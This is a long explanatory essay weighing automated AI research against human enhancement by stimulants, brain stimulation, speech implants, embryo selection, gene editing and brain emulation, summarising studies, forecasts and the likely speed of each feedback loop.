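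The real relationship is probably less strict. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were planning to build them, and automated researchers with fixed compute could look for other kinds. But small experiments can give misleading results. The findings of Anthropic's AI agents, for example, did not transfer cleanly to larger models. Eth and Davidson are probably right that a fixed stock of chips would leave room for a lot of progress. Their argument gives weaker support to the claim that progress would keep accelerating, because that requires efficiency gains in experiments to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

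Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that training compute limits capability less than many outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

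The loop in the calibration could be stronger if researchers have overestimated compute by a growing margin. They usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in compute can't explain, so they would have credited chips with gains that came from better algorithms. The return to research would then be higher than 1, unless research effort had also grown faster than they assumed. An error of the same size every year wouldn't have this effect, because it wouldn't change the estimated growth rate of compute.

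Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even if a model takes little compute to train, finding out how to train it can take thousands of compute-heavy experiments. His account therefore weakens the case that compute limits training, but leaves the case that it limits experiments largely intact.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most worked or had worked at leading AI companies or universities. They agreed that recursive improvement was possible, and 17 described similar steps towards it, in which AI would first help with programming and then gradually take over research. They disagreed about what would happen next, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth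 than researchers at the companies.

Company researchers may have been less sceptical because they had seen stronger evidence, or because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join those companies. The interviews can't separate these explanations. The interviews' definition of an intelligence explosion also included exponential growth, so a participant could have expected an "explosion" without expecting progress to keep accelerating.

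The sample isn't representative either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of them because they had published on related subjects or been recommended by another participant. Twenty of the 25 participants considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but people who worry about this may have been more willing to discuss it. One professor expected the human to "become the bottleneck" and companies to try to remove people from the process.

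In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Both groups answered before Anthropic's progress sped up. In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Such a system would remove the need for human researchers, but its successors would still have to share a limited supply of chips.

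## How much can drugs, brain stimulation and implants improve thinking?

Drugs, brain stimulation and implants could help working scientists, whereas embryo selection would take a generation to produce new ones. But most research on these three methods aims to treat patients. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) count an intervention as an enhancement only if it raises an ability above the normal range or gives a person one that people normally lack. Some treatments are also enhancements by this definition. For example, a paralysed woman who moves a cursor by thought can use a computer again, through an ability that healthy people don't have.

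### Stimulants and modafinil

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine mainly for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Both drugs strengthen the effects of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells and influence motivation and attention. Methylphenidate blocks the protein that clears dopamine from the gap between cells. Dextroamphetamine does this and also makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil, a treatment for excessive sleepiness, also slows the clearing of dopamine, but it affects several other chemicals, so researchers understand it less well.

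*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled placebo-controlled trials of single doses. Across all mental tests, methylphenidate raised scores by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. A gain of 0.21 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Methylphenidate helped most with recall and sustained attention, raising scores on each by a little over 0.4 standard deviations.

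Older estimates were sometimes much higher. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (2015) cites a meta-analysis in which methylphenidate had an effect of 1.4 standard deviations, more than three times the 2020 estimate for recall. According to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, the benefit was limited to memory, with no significant gain in attention or in executive function, which includes planning and resisting impulses.

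Stimulants improve memory mainly when researchers test people some time after they have learned something. *The impact of neuroscience on society* (2015) suggests that this is because the drugs help the brain store memories. Other benefits may come from being more alert. Stimulants shorten reaction times much as caffeine does, and they help people more when they are short of sleep, as *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* (2022) notes. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that drugs are no more effective than computer training, exercise or sleep.

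Results on harder tests conflict. In *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking*, healthy volunteers on modafinil made fewer wrong choices on planning puzzles than those on a placebo, especially on puzzles that needed six moves. But *Enhancement stimulants* describes a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamines, that found no effect on any of many measures of executive function, memory and creativity. That trial had only enough participants to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed gains as small as those in the 2020 meta-analysis.

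### More effort, worse moves

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested all three drugs on the knapsack problem, which is closer in difficulty to real work. Participants are given items with different weights and values, and must choose the most valuable set that a knapsack can carry. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms and there are three items, one weighing 6 kilograms and worth £66, and two weighing 5 kilograms and worth £50 each. The obvious method is to start with the item worth most per kilogram. That is the £66 item, which leaves no room for either of the others, although those two together are worth £100. With many items, finding the best set takes a systematic search.

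Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions at least a week apart. They took a different drug or a placebo each time, without knowing which, and then tried eight knapsack problems twice each. They found the best answer on about half of their attempts, and the drugs did not significantly change that rate.

The drugs did change how people worked. Participants on methylphenidate spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt, and almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after the placebo. On either methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine, they also moved items in and out of the knapsack six or seven more times. Modafinil's effects on effort were smaller and may have been due to chance. But with all three drugs, each move added less value, and the final knapsacks were worth slightly less. The first full knapsack people tried also had less in common with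 the best one, so Bowman and colleagues think the drugs made the search more random.

People whose moves were better than average after the placebo tended to make worse moves than average on the drugs, and vice versa. If this applied to scientists, stimulants would harm the best problem-solvers most. However, people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, which is odd because the two drugs work in such similar ways. The results for individuals may therefore be less reliable than the average drop in quality.

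The trial tested only single doses, so regular users might respond differently. Participants also took four standard laboratory tests, and the drugs' effects on those scores did not predict their effects on the knapsack problem, which casts doubt on the usual way of testing these drugs. A drug that improves someone's score on a memory test could still make that person worse at planning an experiment.

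### Currents and magnetic pulses

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, making the nerve cells beneath them slightly more or less likely to fire. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults, using only outcomes that at least two research groups had measured. None of their 59 analyses showed a significant effect on thinking. Many combined only a few small studies, so a small benefit remains possible.

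Repeated sessions of alternating current have given better results, at least in older people. The current can be tuned to the rhythms in which groups of nerve cells fire. Grover and colleagues (2022) stimulated people for 20 minutes a day on four consecutive days, in experiments with 150 people aged 65 to 88. Those who received the real treatment remembered more words from lists than those who received a sham version, and the benefit lasted at least a month. The participants who started with the poorest mental performance gained most, so the treatment may have restored some abilities lost with age. The results are therefore weak evidence that it would help a healthy 35-year-old scientist.

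In magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head produces a rapidly changing magnetic field, which creates currents in the brain. Wang and colleagues (2014) stimulated a region connected to the hippocampus, a structure essential to memory, for five days in 16 healthy adults. Their memory for pairs of faces and words improved. Hendrikse and colleagues (2020) also stimulated participants over several days but found no effect on this kind of memory.

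These methods are at least fairly safe. Erler and Müller report that direct current stimulation has a good safety record in healthy people and patients, although its long-term effects remain uncertain. The lack of evidence for a large benefit is a bigger obstacle than the risk.

### A year of school

Ordinary schooling has stronger evidence behind it than any of these drugs or devices. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by about one to five points.

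People who stay in school longer often had higher scores to begin with, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used three kinds of study that try to separate cause from effect. Studies that adjusted for an earlier test score gave an estimated gain of about 1.2 IQ points per extra year of school. Studies of changes in the law, such as a higher school-leaving age, gave about 2.1 points. Studies that compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school gave about 5.2 points. These children are almost the same age but have had different amounts of schooling.

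A standard deviation in IQ is 15 points, so the gain of one to five points from schooling is about 0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations. The upper end is larger than methylphenidate's average effect, and the gains from schooling appear to last for life, while a dose of methylphenidate wears off within hours. But most scientists have already spent about twenty years in education, so they have much less to gain from more of it than children do.

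### Implants that restore speech

Brain-computer interfaces have produced far more dramatic results, but they restore communication rather than improving thinking. When paralysed people try to speak or move, their brains often still produce the necessary signals. An implant records these signals, and a computer turns them into words or cursor movements.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extensive example. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the speech area of the brain of a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which had paralysed him and severely impaired his speech. Every 80 milliseconds, software estimates which speech sounds he is trying to make. A language model then finds the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

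Over nearly two years, the man used the system for more than 3,800 hours at home with no researchers present. He communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. He rated 53 per cent of his sentences as exactly right without correction, 13 per cent as right after he corrected them, and 26 per cent as mostly right.

In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, he reached 31 words a minute when he tried to speak aloud, and the system got more than 99 per cent of the words right. When he only mouthed the words, which tired him less, he reached 50 words a minute with 96.5 per cent accuracy. He could also move a cursor by imagining hand movements.

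Other implants have reached similar speeds. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025) reports 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000, each from one participant. In 2025, Jude and colleagues decoded the finger movements that two paralysed people attempted on an imaginary keyboard, and one of them reached 22 words a minute. Paradromics, an American implant company, announced in September 2026 that its first participant had used a fully implanted device to talk to her grandchildren on the phone, choosing her own words.

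| Method | People | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant | 2 with paralysis | up to 22 |
| Smartphone typing | healthy | 36 |
| Speech implant, everyday use | 1 with ALS | 56 |
| Fastest speech implant, small vocabulary | 1 with paralysis | 78 |
| Expert typing | healthy | 120 |
| Conversation | healthy | 160 |

Someone who can speak would therefore communicate more slowly through any of these implants. The implants also make errors and require surgery, and the one used by the man with ALS took about 20 minutes to set up each day.

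Methods that need no surgery are further behind. In *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings to reconstruct sentences that 35 healthy volunteers typed from memory. On average, they got 29 per cent of characters wrong with a scanner that detects the brain's magnetic fields, and 65 per cent wrong with electrodes on the scalp. The volunteers were already typing, so a keyboard would have captured the sentences faster and with almost no errors.

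### Ten bits a second

Better electrodes and software will probably close much of this gap, but they may not take healthy people far beyond what they can already do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

They estimate how many different things a person could have done in a given time, counting only the differences that matter to the task. For typing, they ignore how hard each key is hit because it doesn't change the text. An expert typist produces two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that this amounts to choosing among about 1,000 possible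 strings of letters every second.

Slow fingers do not seem to explain the low rate, because people are also slow at taking in information. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record-holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits a second. A memory champion memorized the order of a pack of cards at about 18 bits a second.

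The figure of about 10 bits a second is rough. Zheng and Meister list estimates from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, including 39 for speech across 17 languages. These rates are all tiny compared with what the senses take in. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

If the estimate is right, healthy people have little to gain from a faster connection. Elon Musk has said that his implant company, Neuralink, aims to solve a "bandwidth problem", because fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work just as well. By their arithmetic, the man with ALS communicates at about 4.7 bits a second, and someone talking at 160 words a minute at about 13.

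Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* why adding electrodes may not help much. An interface with a thousand times as many electrodes might record vastly more brain activity, but much of it would be activity the person doesn't mean to communicate, such as words they considered and rejected or movements they prepared but never made. The person still has to decide what to say and confirm that the computer has understood. Early gains can be large because the implant bypasses a damaged route out of the brain. After that, how fast people form intentions limits further gains.

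Jiang has similar doubts about uploading skills. One pianist's brain activity would not work in another pianist's brain, because it depends on the first pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write factual knowledge into the brain. Such an implant might be much more useful to a scientist than one that speeds up typing.

### Is there really a limit?

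The main objection to the estimate is that it ignores everything the brain does without conscious thought. According to Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times in 2024 that including the signals for standing and walking would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

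Paradromics, a company that promotes high-data-rate implants, estimates that describing movement takes about 465 bits a second. It considers 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, measured 10 times a second (14 × log₂(10) × 10). This estimate is too high because it treats every position as equally likely at every moment. Joints move together, and an arm's current position largely determines where it will be a tenth of a second later. Still, the real rate for movement could be well above 10 bits a second, which is a good reason to expect more from implants that control robotic limbs than from implants that transmit thoughts.

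The limit may also vary with the task. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, asked people to follow a moving target and found that they processed more information when the task was harder. This suggests that the limit isn't fixed, although people may work below their limit when a task is easy. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, used a different laboratory method and estimated that cognitive control, which selects what reaches conscious thought, has a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits a second.

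All these measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so, as Jiang acknowledges, they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that never reaches the mouth or hands. The speedcubing result makes such a stream less likely, but it comes from one kind of task. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, and that nobody knows why it exists.

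Bit rate is also a poor measure of the quality of thought. Einstein needed only a few dozen bits to write down E = mc². An implant that improved memory or reasoning could make someone a much better scientist without making them communicate any faster.

### General reasoning

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common general intelligence. To show that a method raises it, researchers would need to find gains on many different tests that participants had not practised. To show that the gains last, they would also need to find them after the dose had worn off or the training had ended.

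No drug has met this standard in healthy adults. The planning result for modafinil comes closest, but it made people's moves worse on the knapsack problem. The stimulation studies with positive results measured memory. Mental exercises have not done better. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reviewed 87 publications on training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People improved at tasks like the ones they had practised, but the review found no convincing evidence that they reasoned better.

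No one has tested implants this way. The man with ALS regained a way to express the reasoning ability he already had, and no trial has shown that an implant makes a healthy person reason better.

Schooling raises scores on a wide range of tests, but even this may not be a gain in general intelligence. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took a set of different tests at about 70. Those with more education did better than their childhood scores predicted, but the pattern fitted gains in particular skills better than a gain in general intelligence, the factor the tests have in common.

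## How far could genetic selection, gene editing or brain emulation raise ability?

Drugs and implants have to work with the brain a person already has, while embryo selection lets a couple choose which of several possible children to have. It depends on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Couples often produce several embryos, so the clinic can take a few cells from each and have the DNA read before the parents choose.

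Clinics have long used this method to avoid diseases caused by a single gene. Using it for intelligence is harder, because thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, most of them very slightly. Researchers look for these variants by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They add up the estimated effects of the variants a person carries to get a polygenic score, which predicts how well that person will do on a test.

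For embryo selection, the score has to predict differences between siblings. Siblings differ genetically because each parent passes on a random half of their DNA. This leaves only half as much genetic variation among siblings as in the whole population, as the geneticist Sasha Gusev explains in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* (2024).

Family background can also make a score look better than it is. If a variant is common in rich families, whose children do well on tests because of the money, it will seem to raise intelligence, but it can't help anyone choose between two embryos that would grow up in the same home. Scott Alexander (2025), in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, notes that companies therefore need to check their scores on pairs of siblings.

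### The best of ten

Suppose a couple has ten embryos whose predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the embryo with the highest prediction instead of a random one therefore raises the expected IQ by 1.54 × 3, or about 4.6 points.

The spread of the predictions depends on how good the score is:

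spread = 15 × √(R²/2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population, and R² is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the score explains, excluding the effect of family background. The formula halves R² because siblings have half the population's genetic variation. A spread of 3 points requires an R² of 8 per cent. Because of the square root, a score has to explain four times as much variation to double the gain.

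| Embryos | Best embryo, in standard deviations above average | Gain with a spread of 3 points | Gain with a spread of 4.65 points | Gain with a spread of 7.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 | 11.7 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 24.3 |

Extra embryos soon add little. Going from ten to a thousand only about doubles the gain, and Gusev considers even ten healthy embryos optimistic. If the best embryo fails to implant, the couple must use the second-best, which in a group of ten is only about one standard deviation above average.

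The last column matches the projections in Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed a spread of 7.5 points, which would require a score that explains half of all variation in IQ. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues estimated a much lower gain of about 2.5 points with the scores and numbers of embryos then available. In large families with grown children, they also found that the child with the highest genetic score for height usually wasn't the tallest.

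These estimates are compatible, since Shulman and Bostrom were asking what a future predictor might do. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points with the best genetic score of 2016, and at most 9 points if a score captured everything that common variants could explain.

### How good are the predictors now?

Predictors have improved a lot since 2019. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* describes a score from Herasight, an embryo-screening company, that explained 16.4 per cent of the variation in a reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence cognitive abilities* puts the best earlier result among unrelated people at 11 per cent. When Herasight's researchers compared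 4,642 pairs of siblings, their score explained less of the variation, about 13 per cent. At that level, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would give a gain of 5.8 IQ points.

They then corrected for measurement error in the test, which has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes. People who take it twice often get quite different scores, and this noise makes the link between genes and ability look weaker than it is. The correction raises the share explained to about 21 per cent and the gain to 7.4 points, the highest estimate from either company. Correcting is reasonable in principle, because parents would care about a child's ability rather than a score on a short quiz, but it makes the result depend on an estimate of how noisy the test is.

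Nucleus Genomics, a competitor, announced a similar result in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model explained about 19 per cent of the variation within families. Nucleus advertises a 14.3-point IQ gap among ten embryos, which is the expected difference between the best and the worst. By the company's own method, the best embryo's expected gain over an average one is 7.2 points. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, cites an outside analysis that estimates this gain at closer to 5 points.

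Gusev calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most about 6 points, based on a study of siblings in which common variants explained 14 per cent of the variation in cognitive scores. Imperfect tests lower that percentage, which may be why the companies' results seem to exceed the limit. If the tests were as noisy as the UK Biobank's, common variants would explain about 23 per cent of the variation in underlying ability, and the limit would be 7.8 points. Herasight's and Nucleus's results may therefore be close to the most that selecting on common variants can achieve. Rarer variants could raise the limit somewhat.

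A gain of 7 points is an average, and individual children would vary widely around it. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, which is typical, a child from the top-scoring embryo would have roughly a 30 per cent chance of a lower IQ than a child from a randomly chosen embryo.

The estimates also come from adults and children whose parents did not select them, and nobody has followed a group of selected children to see whether they do better. Herasight keeps its exact method secret, so outsiders can't rebuild the score and check it. The score's effect was about a third smaller among African Americans than among Americans of European ancestry, because most of the DNA data come from Europeans.

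The National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, concluded in September 2026 that the embryo-testing company Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. It was still offering predictions of intelligence in December, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine holds that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening.

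### Repeating the selection in a laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger gains if researchers could repeat the selection many times before anyone was born. They would start with embryos from several couples, keep those with the highest scores and turn their cells into stem cells. They would then grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells, combine them into new embryos and select again. Each generation might take months instead of decades.

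Shulman and Bostrom estimate that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add less than 65 IQ points, and ten rounds less than 130. With a predictor as good as Nucleus says its own is, five rounds would add at most about 36 points. The real gain would be smaller, since each round leaves less genetic variation for the next. The predictor would also become less accurate as the embryos became less like the people in its data.

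The crucial step, growing eggs from stem cells, works in mice. In 2016, Japanese researchers did this entirely in the laboratory, fertilised the eggs and produced healthy pups. By 2025, researchers had grown only early precursors of eggs and sperm from human stem cells. That year, a team at Oregon Health & Science University instead put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg and made it discard half of its chromosomes. It discarded them at random, so the resulting embryos had abnormal sets of chromosomes.

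Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is epigenetic (*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, 2024). Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks on their DNA that help control which genes the embryo switches on. Nobody fully understands which marks a healthy human embryo needs or how to give them to a lab-grown cell. Mistakes could cause serious disorders, and cells also pick up new mutations as they grow in a dish.

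Benson-Tilsen, an enthusiast who wants to create people able to solve the problem of controlling advanced AI, calculates that raising a polygenic score by ten standard deviations would add about 50 IQ points. The score he uses explains 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is about one-third, and a rise of ten standard deviations in the score corresponds to a little over three in IQ. Herasight's score now reaches that accuracy even among siblings. But nobody alive is anywhere near ten standard deviations above average on such a score, so the prediction cannot be checked against real people.

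### Editing many genes

Gene editing could change an embryo's DNA directly, without relying on a chance combination of the parents' genes. The best-known method, CRISPR, uses a short guide molecule to bring a cutting protein to a chosen place in the DNA. Newer versions can change a single letter without cutting through both strands.

Gene editing is difficult to use for this because each variant has so little effect. Suppose, for simplicity, that 10,000 variants with equal effects account for 35 per cent of the variation in IQ, and that half of all copies in the population are the favourable version. Changing one copy would then add about an eighth of an IQ point, and a hundred correct edits would add about 12.5 points.

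It is also hard to know which variants to change. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant with no effect on intelligence can still predict it by sitting near one that does affect it. Selecting embryos with the first variant still works, because they usually carry the second too, but editing the first would achieve nothing. The risk of damage also grows with the number of edits. If each edit independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing serious damage, an embryo with a hundred edits would have only a 37 per cent chance of escaping it.

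Editing a single gene already works as a treatment. Since 2023, regulators have approved a sickle-cell therapy in which doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them and put them back. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls after trying to disable one gene in each embryo, but the resulting changes were not the ones he had intended and probably did not reach every cell. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

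Animals can survive many genetic edits. The American company eGenesis has made pigs with 69 changes to their DNA so that surgeons can transplant their kidneys into people. Its scientists edited cells in a dish, discarded the failures, and then cloned pigs from good cells. No one has produced a person this way. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight said that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

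Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Benson-Tilsen guesses that it could add at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. He expects a much smaller gain than embryo editing could offer, because many of the relevant genes have their effect before adulthood and the editing tools would reach only some of the cells. There is no evidence in humans that editing adult brain cells would raise IQ at all.

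### Genes with several effects

A variant that raises test scores may also do something harmful. Benson-Tilsen describes a rule of thumb, called Algernon's law, that a change to the brain that could easily have evolved but didn't probably had a drawback. That drawback may no longer matter. For example, a brain that burns more energy was a serious problem when food was scarce, but is hardly one for people with plenty to eat. Natural selection also never eliminates all the slightly harmful mutations people carry, so removing some of them could help without any trade-off.

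The evidence so far is fairly reassuring for small changes. Among American children of European ancestry, those with higher Herasight scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, slept better and did not show more autistic traits. However, Gusev describes a puzzling result from the UK Biobank, where variants that seemed to raise a child's cognitive ability directly tended to have the opposite association when only the parents carried them. He suspects hidden errors in the data, which would be a reason to distrust the scores rather than evidence of harm.

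We can't use any of this to predict the effects of very large changes. In the simplified model with 10,000 variants, giving an average embryo every favourable copy would add more than 1,200 IQ points. That number is meaningless, because the tests stop far below it and variants that are harmless one at a time could interact badly. The model must fail somewhere between 7 and 1,200 points, but we can't work out where using data from ordinary people.

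Animal breeding shows that selection can push a trait far beyond its original range. By 2005, farmers were raising meat chickens that weighed more than four times as much as a 1957 breed at the same age. But these fast-growing birds are prone to leg problems and heart failure.

### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Whole brain emulation would replace living tissue with software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think as it does. Researchers would have to scan the brain, turn the scan into a working model and run it on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides current research into mapping the brain's connections, recording its activity and modelling how it computes.

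Researchers map the connections between nerve cells by preserving a brain, cutting it into extremely thin slices and photographing them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each cell from slice to slice. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 nerve cells and 50 million connections. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about 500 million connections, and recordings of how tens of thousands of its cells responded while the mouse watched videos. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and more than a million times the volume of the mouse sample.

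A map of a brain's wiring isn't enough to build a model of the brain. Researchers published the wiring of a worm with 302 nerve cells in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. Photographs show where cells connect, but they don't directly show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. Benson-Tilsen says neuroscientists partly understand what happens inside a nerve cell in less than a second, but know little about slower processes, which thinking probably needs.

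Simple models can still be useful. In 2024, Philip Shiu and his colleagues simulated the fly's brain from its wiring map, using the same basic equation for every cell. When they switched on the simulated cells that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the cells that help a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. But the model can't learn, and it doesn't include hormones.

The largest detailed simulations still run slowly. In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, on the supercomputer Fugaku. It had about 9 million nerve cells and 26 billion connections, and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The team assembled the wiring from general data about mice, so the simulation did not emulate any particular animal. A human brain has nearly ten thousand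 times as many nerve cells as the simulation.

Emulating a fly's brain well enough to reproduce most of its behaviour seems a realistic next goal. A human emulation would need far better scanning, much more computing power, and knowledge that nobody yet has of the brain's slow processes. It would also be hard to test, because a model with small errors might produce no thought at all and leave researchers with little idea of what had gone wrong.

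### Copies and speed

As Chalmers pointed out, even a perfect emulation need not be more intelligent than the original brain. Its advantages come from being software.

An emulation's memories and skills would be data that a computer could copy. The human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections. If four bytes were enough to describe each one, the file would be 400 terabytes, and a network link of 100 gigabits a second could transfer it in about nine hours. The copy would know everything the original knew, whereas a cloned embryo shares only its donor's genes and would have to grow up and learn everything from scratch.

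A brain emulation's speed would depend on its hardware. Signals in the brain travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, and most nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second. No drug or gene can raise these limits a hundredfold. If a computer did the brain's calculations a hundred times as fast, the emulation would do a year's thinking in less than four days.

Each copy of an emulated brain would need its own computing power, though. Splitting one brain across more chips speeds it up only until the chips spend most of their time exchanging signals. A thousand copies of one mathematician could work on different problems, but they would begin with the same blind spots and might all miss the same solution.

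Researchers could experiment on an emulation in ways that would be impossible with a living brain. They could change one part, compare the result with an unchanged copy and restore the original if the change did harm. They could also add simulated nerve cells, because the size of a skull would not limit the software. Benson-Tilsen considers this freedom useful but dangerous, because repeated changes could leave a mind that still reasons like a person but no longer has human values.

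## How fast could human enhancement feed back on itself?

Human enhancement feeds back on itself only if enhanced people go on to invent better enhancements. In *SRG 4* (2014), an online reading group discussion, one participant rewrote I. J. Good's intelligence explosion argument with people in place of machines, so that an ultraintelligent person produces even better people and an explosion follows.

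Another participant replied that nobody, however intelligent, could master every field at once, because learning each one takes time. The rewritten argument also leaves out the wait for the better people, which is about 25 years for an enhanced child.

### One trip around the loop

Before people with one enhancement can start work on the next, someone has to invent the first one, test it, win approval for it and persuade people to use it. Some of those users must also be, or become, researchers in the right field. The table gives rough, illustrative ranges for each delay.

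| Enhancement | Invent, test and approve | Adopt | Users become researchers | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 10–15 years | 1–2 years | No delay if they already are | 11–17 years |
| Implant | 10–20 years | 2–5 years | Up to a year to learn to use it | 12–26 years |
| Selected embryo | 0–10 years | 1–10 years | 25–30 years | 26–50 years |
| Emulation, after the first one works | Weeks to months | Hours or days | No delay | Weeks to months |

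A new drug usually takes more than ten years to get from the laboratory to approval, and this accounts for nearly all of the delay in enhancing people with drugs. Regulators mostly judge drugs as treatments for illness, so an enhancer would probably be approved for patients before healthy scientists used it, as happened with methylphenidate and modafinil.

Showing that a drug or implant made adults more intelligent would also take a long time. People get better at tests with practice, and someone with a changed brain might need years to develop new ways of thinking. Benson-Tilsen expects researchers would have to run many such experiments one after another, which could take decades without a very large project.

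Implants also need better hardware. According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, today's implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, while a major effect on problem-solving would probably require more than a million. That is at least two tenfold increases, and Benson-Tilsen thinks each could take several years. Current electrodes also kill more nerve cells than they record from, so adding more of them would do serious damage.

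With embryo selection, most of the delay comes after the invention, because the child has to grow up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed five to ten years to collect enough genetic data, ten years for many parents to adopt the method, and 20 to 25 years for the children to become productive. Adding these up, he concluded that genetic enhancement was unlikely to affect society much before the middle of the century.

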